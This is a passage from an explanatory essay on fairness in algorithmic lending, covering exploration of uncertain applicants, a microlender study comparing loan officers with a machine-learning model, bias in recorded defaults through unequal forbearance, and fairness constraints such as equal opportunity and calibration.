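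The same experiment takes a small lender longer and benefits it less. If only 500 people from group B apply each month, a 2% lottery produces ten loans a month and takes nearly six years to reach 700. The lender could instead approve 40% of them and finish in three and a half months. But 700 loans precisely estimate only the group's average. To learn separately about renters, the self-employed and people with thin credit files, the lender would need a sample of each.

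### Approving uncertain cases

A lottery also wastes loans on applicants whom the lender already has good reason to refuse. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) presents a method that concentrates on uncertain cases. It also proves that a lender that always acts on its current best estimate may never reach the right decisions.

In the proof, a tenth of applicants have files with nothing in common with the rest, so other applicants' repayments provide no information about them. The lender should approve this tenth, but they exceed its cutoff by at most about one standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. The early estimate therefore has a fixed chance, at least 16% in the simplest case, of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the lender refuses these applicants from then on, and its losses grow with each refusal.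 Group B is in this position because its true rate is two points above the cutoff, which is less than the standard error of 2.7 points with 100 loans.

Their method adds a margin for uncertainty. The lender approves an applicant when

estimated repayment + margin > cutoff.

The margin is large for people unlike any previous borrower and shrinks as the lender approves more people like them. In a simplified version, the margin is two standard errors. After 100 loans to group B with 88% repaid, the margin is 6.5 points. Adding it to the repayment rate gives 94.5%, so the lender approves. After about 960 more loans, the margin falls below two points, and the lender stops and waits for the results. If the true repayment rate is 92%, the combined estimate will rise to about 91.6% and the lender will approve the group from then on. If the true rate is 88%, the lender will have lost about $21,000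 and can refuse the group with much more confidence.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets, using 5% of each to train a first model and feeding in the rest as new cases. They measured the loss from wrong decisions relative to a model that had all the data. On 1,000 German credit records, the method reduced this loss by 13% to 43% compared with pure exploitation, depending on the cutoff and the type of model. On 690 Australian credit card applications, the reduction ranged from almost nothing to 31%. Exploration therefore helped a lot in some settings, while in others the ordinary variety of applicants was nearly enough. The tests did not measure gaps between groups, and the model received the outcomes of approved cases immediately.

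For neural networks, whose uncertainty is harder to calculate, Pacchiano and colleagues propose a different check. The lender temporarily adds the new applicant to its data as someone who repaid, retrains the model and approves the applicant if the model now predicts repayment. One made-up repayment makes little difference if the records contain many similar people who defaulted, but it can change the prediction if the records contain very few. Among applicants the original model would refuse, this check was three to five times as likely to approve someone who would repay as someone who would default.

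### Keeping error rates equal while learning

A lender may learn about one group faster than another and treat them unequally in the meantime. One way to check is to compare what share of the applicants who would repay are approved in each group (the true positive rate). The lender can't calculate this rate from its own records because it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that simple workarounds for the missing outcomes don't guarantee fairness.

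Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, use exploration to solve this. Their lender first approves everybody, which treats the groups equally by definition and shows whether each applicant repays. It uses those outcomes to find decision rules that make similar errors in both groups, then keeps learning but chooses only among those rules. The main version equalises the share of future defaulters who get a loan, and the same approach works for the share of creditworthy applicants who are refused one.

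The burden is modest for a large lender. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, a lender that expects a million applicants would approve roughly the first 1,000 and could then keep the gap in error rates to about three percentage points. With 10,000 applicants, it would approve about 100 and could guarantee only ten points. Bechavod and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in general. To halve the gap it guarantees, a lender must accept about four times as many mistakes. This is because two populations can look almost identical even though a rule is fair in one and unfair in the other. Until the lender has seen enough people to tell which population it faces, it can be sure of equal error rates only by treating everyone the same.

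The guarantee applies to group averages, so it permits some strange policies. Bechavod and colleagues describe a lender that tosses a coin for each applicant and approves women only on heads and men only on tails. Over many tosses, women and men have equal error rates, even though the decisions have nothing to do with repayment.

### Who bears the cost

If group B's true rate is 88%, the lender in the example loses $15,600, and 84 borrowers default on loans they would not otherwise have had. Defaulting can have serious consequences for them. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studied an Asian microlender that charges late borrowers penalties and contacts people they know. It bars defaulters from borrowing again and reports them to a national credit register.

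Lenders also harm people when they refuse to explore, because they keep turning away good applicants. These applicants are harder to identify than the people harmed by exploring. Of the 700 people in the experiment, 616 would repay even in the bad case, and each of those 616 would gain a loan and a better credit record.

Whether marginal loans help borrowers as a group depends on how much a default hurts compared with how much repayment helps. At a repayment rate of 90%, nine people repay for each one who defaults, so the group's average credit score rises if a default lowers a score by less than nine times as much as a repayment raises it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that lenders can benefit too. If lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point makes them better future customers than refusing them would, a lender that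 gives enough weight to fairness can end up with lower losses than one that gives it little. They found such cases in simulations based on American credit scores. They also warn that a lender judged on accuracy alone can appear to improve because its applicants' prospects have worsened.

To limit the harm, Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, propose giving every applicant a small loan while the lender is learning, and larger ones later to those who turn out to be good risks. No applicant gets worse terms than similar people got earlier. The approach also avoids the objection that lotteries give two people with identical files different answers on the same day.

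But the lender learns slowly from small loans, because most people can repay them. Suppose the repayment rate on $100 loans is 99% if group B is a good risk and 98% if it is a bad one. To estimate a rate of 99% to within half a percentage point, the lender needs about 1,500 loans, more than twice as many as before. It also has to assume that people who repay $100 would repay $1,000.

Governments could pay for exploration instead. Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy for hiring from groups with few records, which ends once there are enough records for employers to keep learning from ordinary hiring. Because the subsidy is temporary, its total cost hardly grows with the number of hires. In lending, a public guarantee on exploratory loans could serve the same purpose, though it would protect the lender and not the borrowers who default. An American lender would also have to be careful about whom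 it included, since a lottery open to only one race would base approvals on race, but it could draw from all the applicants it refuses.

### When old results stop applying

Most of these results assume that the chance of repayment for a given file never changes. Pacchiano and colleagues state this assumption and a second one, that the lender sees the outcome at once. Neither is true of most loans. With one-year loans and a 2% lottery, the lender's newest estimate is based on people who applied 12 to 16 months ago, and a recession may have started since then.

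Changes in a group's repayment rate, like chance, affect the two kinds of error unequally. If group B's repayment rate falls from 92% to 88% while the lender is approving its members, rising defaults will reveal the fall. But if the lender measured 88% during a recession and stopped lending to the group, it won't find out when the rate recovers to 92%. The 88% estimate was correct when the lender made it, but became unfair once the rate recovered.

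A lender therefore can't explore once and stop. Keeping the 2% lottery going would cost about $4,400 a month while the true rate stayed at 88%, but would eventually reveal a recovery worth $222,000 a month. Learning from mortgages takes much longer, because serious trouble may take years to appear. The microloans in the study by Hu and colleagues ran for about six months on average, so the lender could learn from them unusually fast.

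### Officers and a model at a microlender

That study provides the most direct evidence on what officers and a model learn from the same borrowers. Between January 2015 and September 2017, the platform received 311,200 applications for loans averaging about $450. It randomly assigned each application to an officer, who decided without help from a model. The officers approved 44%.

The platform also ran an experiment in which it approved every applicant for a month, which would be about 9,400 loans at its usual volume. Few lenders would accept exploration on this scale. The experiment supplied the outcomes that are usually missing for rejected applicants, so Hu and colleagues could calculate true positive rates directly.

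The officers favoured women, who made up less than a fifth of applicants. Women repaid somewhat better on average, but the officers favoured them by more than their own judgments of credit quality could explain. To separate the causes of this bias, Hu and colleagues built a statistical model of how officers decide. In the model, an officer starts with a belief about a new applicant, based on gender, income, education and similar facts, and revises it after seeing how the person handles a loan. The officer also demands a higher expected profit from men, whatever the evidence. The researchers attribute the part of the bias that fades with evidence to belief and the part that persists to dislike.

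They then simulated the officers' decisions on the applicants from the month without refusals, and repeated the simulation with one or both biases removed. They also trained XGBoost, the machine-learning model that Tenev used, to predict default from the loans that officers approved. The table shows how much higher the true positive rate was for women than for men, in percentage points.

| Who decides | All applicants | New applicants | Repeat applicants |
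|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 9.69 | 12.31 | 5.13 |
| Officers without dislike | 6.94 | 8.62 | 3.85 |
| Officers without the belief about gender | 5.14 | 5.51 | 4.10 |
| Officers without either | 2.48 | 2.04 | 2.70 |
| Model trained on loans the officers approved | 7.49 | 6.86 | 2.05 |
| Model trained on loans that officers without either bias would approve | 5.57 | 3.98 | 1.94 |

The model trained on biased officers' loans had a smaller gap than the officers did, by 23% for all applicants, 44% for new ones and 60% for repeat ones. This supports the claim that a model can be fairer than the people whose records it learns from. But the model still had a gap, and one trained on unbiased officers' loans did even better, at least for new applicants. Some of the officers' bias therefore seems to have remained after training on repayment. Under bias reversal, the model trained on biased officers'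 loans would instead have been the more favourable of the two to men.

The comparison between officers and the model is not exact. The officers' figures are simulations for the whole month, while the researchers tested the model on a third of it. They used the rest to fill in missing outcomes for training. They don't report the margin of error for the difference between the two. The larger reductions are more convincing than the 2.2-point difference for all applicants.

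The researchers also did not retrain the model on loans it had approved. Their results show the effect of one round of training on repayment, but are little evidence of whether more rounds would have narrowed the gap further.

The gap is smaller for repeat applicants because officers have learned about the individual borrower, not about a group. Once a man has repaid a loan, the officer has better evidence about him than his gender. The researchers estimate that officers gave almost no weight to their original belief after seeing a single loan. A model can do the same without retraining, because the repaid loan becomes part of the borrower's file.

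The officers showed little sign of learning about men as a group. Over the 33 months, the gap in approval rates between women and men did not narrow, although officers saw thousands of men repay. They applied what they learned about each man to him alone, and judged the next new applicant by the same belief as before. A model has an advantage for a lender that wants to correct this, because retraining applies the evidence from all past borrowers to every new applicant.

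Learning about individuals also can't help someone who never gets a first loan. Among new applicants who would have repaid, the officers' gap of 12.31 points means that about 123 fewer men than women got a loan for every 1,000 of each. Repeat applicants are also a selected group, because the platform barred anyone who defaulted. Part of the fall in the gap from 12.31 to 5.13 points may therefore reflect this selection rather than learning by the officers.

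Evidence reduced the effect of belief much more than that of dislike. Removing the belief about gender narrows the officers' gap by 6.8 points for new applicants but by only 1.0 for repeat applicants. Removing dislike narrows it by 3.7 and 1.3 points. Officers feel dislike just as strongly toward repeat applicants, but it matters less, probably because these applicants' records make more decisions clear-cut. Dislike nevertheless becomes the larger of the two biases for repeat applicants, and more repayments will not change it.

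This division depends on the researchers' assumption that any bias that persists is dislike. An officer who stubbornly held a false belief, or who thought men's debts were more trouble to collect, would look the same in the data. It is also unclear how mistaken the belief was. Removing it raised the platform's simulated profit by 3.9%, and removing both biases raised it by 6.1%. The gain came mainly from approving more men who would repay, according to the journal version, *Human-Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). That suggests officers exaggerated the difference between men and women, but if they were too strict with everyone, approving more men would have raised profits even if the belief was accurate.

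The researchers suggest training officers out of their biases and having them assess new applicants, while a model assesses repeat ones. In the table, unbiased officers have a gap of 2.04 points for new applicants, against 3.98 for a model trained on their loans. But those officers exist only in the simulation, and no training course can eliminate dislike entirely. The model did better than the platform's actual officers on both new and repeat applicants.

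The evidence the officers used is a further reason for caution. They gave about 98% of the weight to whether a borrower had shown a positive attitude towards the debt when talking to the platform, and only 1% to how many days late the final payment was. The platform's own staff judged and recorded that attitude. If staff considered the same excuse honest from a woman but evasive from a man, each new loan would have reinforced the officers' mistaken belief instead of correcting it.

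## When recorded default is itself biased

Premise 5 is that a recorded default means the same thing in every group. This may not hold, because whether a default is recorded depends on both the borrower and the lender's staff, who decide how long to wait for a late payment, whether to accept smaller payments temporarily and when to write off the loan.

A group can have a higher recorded default rate because staff record its late payments differently, because the lender's treatment pushes more of its members into default, or because its members are in worse circumstances. Only the first is strictly mismeasurement. Suppose two borrowers each pay 40 days late, and staff waive the delay for one but report the other to a credit bureau as a defaulter. Their labels now differ even though they behaved identically. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) warns that a model trained on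 labels biased against a vulnerable group will learn the bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* gives an example from medicine, where an algorithm meant to find the patients with the greatest needs used their healthcare costs as the label and therefore favoured white patients over Black patients.

A lender can also cause the defaults it records. If it charges a group higher rates or refuses them more time to pay, more of them will default. The records are then accurate, and a model trained on them will be too, as long as the lender keeps treating the group the same way.

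Default records can also accurately reflect unequal circumstances. *Racial Differences in Mortgage Refinancing, Distress, and Housing Wealth Accumulation during COVID-19* (Gerardi, Lambie-Hanson and Willen, 2021) reports that US unemployment peaked in April 2020 at 16.7% for Black workers and 14.1% for white workers. The white rate had fallen to 7.0% by September, but the Black rate was still close to 10% in March 2021. People who lose their jobs miss payments whichever lender they use. Records of those missed payments satisfy premise 5, and learning from them makes a model more accurate. Premise 6 addresses whether a lender should charge people more because of such misfortunes.

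### How more data can confirm a false gap

Suppose 8% of borrowers in each of two groups, A and B, have trouble repaying. Some of them get forbearance, which means the lender lets them pause or reduce their payments and catch up later. Forbearance prevents default for half of the struggling borrowers in group A but only a quarter in group B, because staff offer it less often to group B. Recorded default is therefore 4% in A and 6% in B.

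If the borrowers who got no forbearance would have caught up anyway, and staff wrote off their loans too soon, the extra two points in group B's recorded default rate are recording errors. If those borrowers failed because nobody helped them, the lender caused real defaults. The model gets the same data in both cases. To break even on one-year loans of $1,000, the lender would charge group A 4.2% and group B 6.4%. With a cutoff of 5%, it would refuse everyone in group B.

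A larger sample makes the lender more confident in this gap.

| Loans to each group | Estimated gap in default | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 points | 0.1 to 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 1.4 to 2.6 points |
| 100,000 | 2 points | 1.8 to 2.2 points |

The confidence interval allows for chance but not for a fault that affects every record in the same way. Exploration doesn't help either, because if the lender approves a random sample of group B, the same staff will handle the new loans and about 6% will again end in default.

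The lender also cannot find the error by studying its default records more closely, because

recorded default = share in difficulty × (1 − share of those saved by forbearance)

and the records contain only the result. Each of the following situations would produce the same 6% for group B.

| Group B borrowers in difficulty | Share of them saved by forbearance | Recorded default |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | None | 6% |
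| 8% | A quarter | 6% |
| 12% | Half | 6% |

In the top row, 8% of group A fall into difficulty. Group B is safer but still looks riskier. A calibration test would not reveal this, because it treats recorded default as the truth. The same limitation applies to the finding by Coots and colleagues that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same annual rate. This is evidence that the platform underpriced Black borrowers' risk only if it handled late payments the same way for both groups.

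A lender that bars past defaulters, as the Asian microlender did, also bars people it wrongly recorded as defaulters, so it never sees them repay another loan. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) counts such errors among the hardest to correct.

### Who gets forbearance

Recorded default can differ greatly from missed payments, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. US unemployment rose to almost 15% in the spring of 2020, which would normally have caused many more defaults. Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that delinquency rates instead fell from 3% to 1.8%. By May 2021, forbearance had allowed consumers to miss about $86 billion of payments. Under the CARES Act of 2020, people with federally backed mortgages could get forbearance just by asking. If their loans had been up to date before the pandemic, credit bureaus had to keep showing them as up to date.

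*Inequality in the Time of COVID-19* (An, Cordell and colleagues, 2021) uses data on borrowers' actual payments to separate missed payments from recorded delinquency. It covers 1.93 million mortgage borrowers, with forbearance data for about a million of them. The table compares Black and Hispanic borrowers with white borrowers, in percentage points. Delinquent borrowers here are those who missed a payment and never entered forbearance.

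| Measure | Black borrowers | Hispanic borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in 2020, after adjusting for risk and location | 3.0 higher | 2.3 higher |
| Got no forbearance after missing a payment, after the same adjustment | 1.9 lower | 2.1 lower |
| Change in missed payments from 2019 to 2020, unadjusted | 5.7 higher | 5.6 higher |
| Change in delinquency from 2019 to 2020, unadjusted | 3.9 lower | 1.0 lower |

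Among white borrowers who missed a payment, 9.9% got no forbearance, so the adjusted figure for Black borrowers was about 8%. This is the opposite of the pattern in the example. Compared with white borrowers, Black borrowers had a larger rise in missed payments but a larger fall in delinquency. A model trained on 2020 delinquencies would therefore have understated Black borrowers' payment problems relative to white borrowers'. Biased default records can also favour a disadvantaged group.

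Gerardi and colleagues found that borrowers who missed payments entered forbearance at roughly equal rates across racial groups, with about 81% doing so overall, 80% among Black borrowers and 88% among Asian borrowers. DS News reports an Urban Institute study which found that Black and brown homeowners were more likely than white ones to be behind on their mortgages without protection. This gap could arise even if borrowers in trouble were equally likely to get help, because a group that misses more payments will have more unprotected members.

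These results come from an unusual programme that left staff little discretion, since borrowers didn't have to prove hardship. Even so, among borrowers who missed payments, those who had been 30 to 90 days behind before the pandemic were 12.4 percentage points more likely to go without forbearance than those who had been up to date. An and colleagues suggest that the borrowers who had been behind either applied less often or had more trouble getting it. So an early default may reduce the help a borrower gets later and make another default more likely.

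### Loan modifications and collection

Staff had more discretion after the housing crash of 2007. Mortgage servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments, could offer late payers a loan modification, a permanent change in the terms of the loan. Some modifications cut the interest rate or the debt, while others added the missed payments to the debt and raised the borrower's monthly bill.

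In *Sustaining Homeownership After Delinquency*, Collins, Reid and Urban (2015) looked for racial differences in how more than 100 servicers handled about 42,000 subprime mortgages from 2004 to 2006. Among borrowers whose loans were modified, they found no significant racial differences in the type of modification. Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers got slightly larger reductions in their monthly payments than similar white borrowers. In every group, modifications that lowered payments reduced the chance of another default or a foreclosure within a year.

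The evidence on who got a modification is similar. Collins and Reid's earlier paper, *Who receives a mortgage modification?*, found no sign that minority borrowers with subprime loans in California, Oregon and Washington were less likely to get one. Among borrowers at least 60 days behind, servicers modified the loans of 11% of Black, 9% of Hispanic, 6% of Asian and 5% of white borrowers, according to MortgageOrb's *Report Studies Race Differentials In Modification Efforts*. Three studies of New York City also found no significant disadvantage for Black or Hispanic borrowers.

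NCRC's *HAMP Mortgage Modification Survey* conflicts with the studies of loan records. NCRC, a fair-lending advocacy group, surveyed borrowers about the federal programme that, from 2009, paid servicers to modify loans. Among eligible borrowers, white borrowers were almost 50% more likely than Black borrowers to get a modification. The studies of loan records deserve more weight, because a survey's results depend on who answers it. But those records cover mainly subprime loans and New York, so servicers may have behaved differently with other loans or in other places.

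The evidence on debt collection is weaker. NCRC also reports that, among borrowers who had fallen behind, servicers foreclosed more quickly on Black borrowers than on white or Hispanic ones. If that is right, the same missed payments would have become a recorded foreclosure sooner for Black borrowers. But the speed also depends on state law, because some states require a court to approve each foreclosure.

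Credit files can also record defaults unevenly after staff have dealt with the borrower. Blattner and Nelson list several possible causes of error in credit data, including that lenders may report defaults to credit bureaus differently for different groups. Bakker and colleagues found unpaid phone and energy bills in many young adults' files. These bills raise the same issue, because an unpaid bill usually appears in a file only if the company sends it to a debt collector.

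The mortgage evidence doesn't show that staff generally gave minority borrowers less help. It also doesn't show how lenders treat people who fall behind on personal loans, small-business loans and microloans, where researchers seldom know the borrower's race.

### How much treatment affects default

Unequal treatment can distort default records only if treatment affects who defaults, and servicing clearly does. Boctor (2024) used 500,000 credit reports to compare borrowers whose servicers granted pandemic forbearance readily with those whose servicers did not. Which servicer a borrower had was close to random. Forbearance reduced delinquency by up to 5 percentage points and foreclosure by 1 point, and both effects lasted for three years. Some of the early fall in delinquency could reflect the rule that loans in forbearance count as up to date, but that rule cannot explain fewer foreclosures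 years later.

A group's default rate may depend on which companies service its loans. An and colleagues found that borrowers who missed payments were 4.1 percentage points more likely to get forbearance if a bank serviced their mortgage. If one group's loans went mostly to nonbank servicers, its records would look worse even if every servicer treated its own customers equally.

The interest rate affects the risk of delinquency by changing the monthly payment. An and colleagues cite 2017 research by Andreas Fuster and Paul Willen, who found that halving a mortgage borrower's payment cuts that risk by about 55%. If small increases have a proportional effect, raising the rate on a 30-year, $200,000 mortgage from 4% to 5% would increase the payment by 12% and the risk by about 14%, for example from 5% to 5.7%. The 7.9-basis-point gap in the 2019 working paper on mortgage prices would raise the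 risk only from 5% to about 5.05%.

On these figures, overcharging alone is unlikely to sustain a false belief about a group. Suppose a lender wrongly expects 6% of group B to default and charges 6.4% interest, when only 4% would default at the correct interest rate of 4.2%. The amount due on a $1,000 loan rises from $1,042 to $1,064, and the default rate rises to about 4.1%. The next version of the model will predict 4.1%, and the lender will cut the interest rate. Unequal forbearance can sustain the false belief, because recorded default will stay at 6% for as long as staff treat the groups differently.

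This calculation applies a mortgage result to a different kind of loan, and the effect could be larger for people with little money to spare. A high interest rate can also raise the default rate by driving away safe borrowers. The best test would be to offer similar borrowers randomly chosen interest rates and compare how many default.

### Early default at a British lender

A lender can record every default correctly and still train its model on the wrong outcome. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British company that made loans averaging about £290 to people with poor credit, at an average annual rate above 600%. A third of customers' first loans ended in default. Most of the company's profit came from customers who topped up their loan or borrowed again over the next year or two. Whether a customer repaid the first loan explained only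 about a quarter of the differences in long-run profit between customers.

Loan officers could approve or refuse first-time applicants but did not control the interest rate or loan size. Their bonus rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The company had reason to reward early results because 62% of officers left within six months.

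Branches assigned applicants to officers by rotation, so assignment was close to random among officers of a suitable background. Some officers approved many more people than others, which let the researchers compare similar applicants who saw lenient and strict officers. Any difference in average profit between the two groups had to come from marginal borrowers, who got a loan only because their officer was lenient. The method therefore avoids the problem of inframarginality. The data cover 45,507 applications and 254 officers from 2012 to 2014.

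| Marginal borrowers | Long-run profit per borrower | Early default on the first loan |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the UK | £197 | 45% |
| Immigrants | £767 | 43% |
| Younger | £340 | 50% |
| Older | £688 | 35% |
| Men | £171 | 51% |
| Women | £161 | 43% |

Among borrowers who were only just approved, immigrants were nearly four times as profitable as people born in the UK, and older borrowers were twice as profitable as younger ones. Officers were therefore holding immigrants and older people to a stricter standard, measured by long-run profit. There was no such difference between men and women. None of the differences was statistically significant when measured by early default, which affected the officers' bonuses.

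Dobbie and colleagues conclude that the bonus caused the bias. Immigrants and older customers were more likely to default early than other customers who were equally profitable in the long run, perhaps because they had less cash to cover an unexpected bill. An officer who wanted to avoid early defaults would refuse too many of these applicants, even without disliking them or holding false beliefs about them. Immigrants also usually saw an officer of the same ethnic background, which makes simple prejudice less likely.

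The results on early default are too imprecise to prove this. The margin of error for immigrants is about plus or minus 22 percentage points. Older marginal borrowers defaulted 14 points less often than younger ones, which is what prejudice against older people would produce, but chance could also explain it. The researchers are generous in describing the officers as almost as good as a model at avoiding early defaults. The second most lenient fifth of officers had a refusal rate 8.5 points higher than the most lenient fifth and a default rate 2.3 points lower. A model that refused the same number of applicants could have lowered the default rate by 4.8 points.

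The profit comparison supports their explanation better. The extra refusals by those stricter officers lowered profit by £29 per applicant, whereas a model trained on long-run profit could have raised it by £38. More experienced officers were slightly better than new ones at avoiding early defaults, but worse at choosing profitable customers. They had plenty of feedback, and seem to have learned from it to do better on the measure used to calculate their bonus.

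A model trained on early default would have the same problem. Even with enough data to predict early default perfectly, it would refuse immigrants and older people who were as profitable as the people it approved. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a model trained on long-run profit instead would raise profit by 21% per applicant, and they found no sign that its predictions were biased by nationality, age or sex. The 21% estimate depends on the model correctly predicting the profit from applicants who never got a loan.

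Long-run profit has drawbacks as a target. It takes a year or two to observe, so the lender learns more slowly. Dobbie and colleagues also measured it as payments received minus money lent, which leaves out the cost of serving each customer. At these interest rates, a customer can be profitable because they keep borrowing at great expense, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether more of this credit would make people better off. Targeting profit would remove a bias in whom the company approves, but it would not show whether the loans were good for immigrants and older people.

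### Defaults as real losses

A lender could object that a default costs it money however it arose. If 6% of group B's loans default and the lender charges B the same 4.2% interest it charges group A, it will lose about $21 on each $1,000 loan to B. The 6% figure is a correct forecast of losses under the lender's current practices.

This answer works well for defaults caused by unequal circumstances but poorly for uneven recording, because a recorded default may not mean a loss. If staff label a borrower a defaulter after 40 days and the borrower then pays in full, the lender loses almost nothing. Similarly, customers of the British lender who defaulted early could still be profitable over a longer period.

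When the lender's own treatment causes the defaults, the loss is real but avoidable. If staff gave group B the same help as group A, group B would repay two more of every 100 loans, saving the lender up to $2,000 minus the cost of forbearance. A lender that raises group B's interest rate instead is charging borrowers for the worse service it gives them. If staff withheld help because of a borrower's race, that would also be disparate treatment, even if the lender's forecasts were accurate.

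Default records also affect other lenders. If one bank refuses to give a customer more time to repay, other banks will see the resulting default in the customer's credit file. A bank that would have given the customer more time may then overestimate the customer's risk.

### Finding errors in the records

The simplest remedy is to train the model on whether borrowers fall into difficulty, measured before staff respond. In the example, the lender would find a rate of 8% in each group. The first missed payment could serve as a rough measure, but many people who miss a payment recover, and the ability to recover is part of being a good risk. Among borrowers who first missed payments in February 2020, Gerardi and colleagues found that 35% of white borrowers and 44% of Black borrowers were still behind in October. A model trained only on first missed payments would not capture that difference,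 whether it came from the borrowers' finances or from how servicers treated them.

An audit of servicing can find the cause directly by comparing how often staff help borrowers in each group who are in similar difficulty. It needs less data than a comparison of default rates. With 1,000 loans to each group, 80 borrowers per group would be in difficulty, and staff would have kept 40 in group A and 20 in group B from defaulting. That gap is more than three times its standard error, while the gap in default rates is only about twice its standard error. The lender could then estimate group B's default rate under equal treatment as 8% × ½ = 4%. This assumes that forbearance would work as well for borrowers who didn't get it as for those who did. If staff had picked the borrowers most likely to recover, the true figure would be above 4%.

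Audits also need good records of who asked for help and which group they belonged to. Collins and colleagues note that race or ethnicity was missing from 79% of the records of active permanent modifications in the federal modification programme.

A lender can randomise loan terms to answer questions that an audit cannot. It could offer forbearance by lottery to borrowers in difficulty and measure how much it reduces default in each group. It could also apply the same forbearance rule to everyone and see whether the gap in default between groups disappears. With about 1,900 new loans to each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points if one remained. Experiments with interest rates would show how many defaults the rates themselves cause. A forbearance lottery would leave some borrowers in difficulty without help, but the lender could limit this harm by using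 the lottery only when it had too few staff to help everyone.

Many lenders may already assign late accounts to staff by rotation. This natural experiment would let them measure how strictness affects default by comparing strict staff with lenient staff, as the study of the British lender did with loan officers. The comparison would not reveal a bias that all staff share equally, because every borrower in group B would face it whoever handled the account.

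### Correcting the model with a fairness constraint

A lender that cannot correct its records might still be able to correct the model with a fairness constraint, a condition that the model's decisions must meet while it otherwise makes as few errors as possible. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that a constraint called equal opportunity can completely undo label bias under certain assumptions. It requires the true positive rate, as measured in the biased records, to be the same in both groups.

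Suppose a lender has recorded loan outcomes for 2,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, half the people have files that look safe, and 80% of them repay, compared with 20% of the other half. The best rule is to approve the safe-looking half of each group. But staff have wrongly recorded a random half of the people in group B who repaid as defaulters. Only 200 of the 500 safe-looking people in group B therefore appear to have repaid, so a model that simply minimises errors on these records will refuse the whole group.

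| Rule | Errors according to the records | True errors | True positive rate in the records: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the safe-looking half of A and nobody in B | 650 | 900 | 80%, 0% |
| Approve the safe-looking half of both groups | 750 | 600 | 80%, 80% |
| Refuse everyone | 1,250 | 1,500 | 0%, 0% |

The constraint rules out refusing only group B, because the true positive rates would be 80% for group A and 0% for group B. Refusing everyone would equalise the rates but create too many errors in group A. The best remaining option is to approve the safe-looking half of both groups. This meets the constraint because the random mistakes removed half of group B's recorded repayments from the safe-looking files and half from the risky-looking files, so the rule still approves 200 of the remaining 250, or 80%.

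The theorem gives the exact condition for this to work. Let r be group B's share of the data, η the chance that a person's true outcome differs from the best prediction, and ν the share of repayments in group B that staff record as defaults. If no records are missing, the constraint recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

In the example, r is one third, η is 20% and ν is 50%, so the left side is about 0.33. If group B makes up no more than a third of the data and η is below 25%, the condition holds for any ν below 100%. A large group A with correct records therefore prevents the model from refusing everyone.

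Equalised odds, however, would exclude the best rule, because this fairness constraint also requires lenders to approve the same share of defaulters in each group. Under the best rule, that share would be 20% in A but appear to be 40% in B, because many of B's recorded defaulters actually repaid. Lenders could instead give more weight to group B's recorded repayments. In the example, counting each one three times would make the two groups' repayment rates equal and restore the best rule. Blum and Stangl show that this can fail if some of group B's records are also missing.

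Their theorem depends on strong assumptions. The groups must be equally likely to repay and equally easy to predict, and group A's records must be correct. The data must include each person's group or allow the model to infer it. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and equal weight on both kinds of error, whereas a lender usually loses more from a default than it gains from a good loan.

Biased forbearance would probably break the assumption that the mistakes are random, because staff can deny forbearance only to people who fall into difficulty, and those people are more likely to have risky-looking files. Suppose staff again mislabel half of group B's 500 repayments, but this time they mislabel all 100 from risky-looking files and 150 of the 400 from safe-looking ones. The best rule now approves all 250 of group B's remaining recorded repayers, so its true positive rate appears to be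 100%, against 80% in group A. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to approve more people in A or refuse some safe-looking people in B, so the constraint could harm the group it was meant to protect.

The constraint can also mislead a lender if the groups actually differ in how often they repay, for example because one has lost more jobs. The lender cannot determine this from default records alone, so it would first need other evidence, such as an audit of who gets forbearance.

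## Group gaps that remain under accurate prediction

Even if the default records pass an audit and the lender's model predicts default as well as its data allow, one group may default more often than another. A lender using the model will then approve a smaller share of that group or charge its members more. Premise 6 is that accurate prediction is enough for fair treatment. Repayment data alone can't settle whether Premise 6 is true, because people disagree about which comparison between groups matters, and the comparisons can give opposite answers.

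### Calibration against equal true positive rates

A model is calibrated if, among people it gives a 95% chance of repaying, about 95% repay in every group. Another test of fairness looks at the applicants in each group who would repay and compares the share the lender approves, called the true positive rate.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for the one-year, $1,000 loans at 11.1% interest, on which the lender breaks even if 90% of borrowers repay. Each applicant has either a strong file or a weak one. In both groups, people with strong files repay 95% of the time and people with weak files repay 70% of the time. The model predicts these rates accurately, and the lender approves only applicants with strong files.

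| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a strong file | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants with a weak file | 200 | 600 |
| Applicants who would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 760 | 380 |
| True positive rate | 84.4% | 47.5% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and two people with the same kind of file always get the same decision. Yet the lender refuses 53% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 16% of the people in group A who would.

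To raise B's rate to 84.4%, the lender would have to approve about 422 of the group's weak files. About 127 of those borrowers would default, and the lender would lose about $94,000 on them, more than the $67,000 it earns on all the strong files. It could instead lower A's rate to 47.5% by refusing 350 people with strong files, which would cost about $19,000. A lender that cared only about profit would choose this option, which helps nobody in group B.

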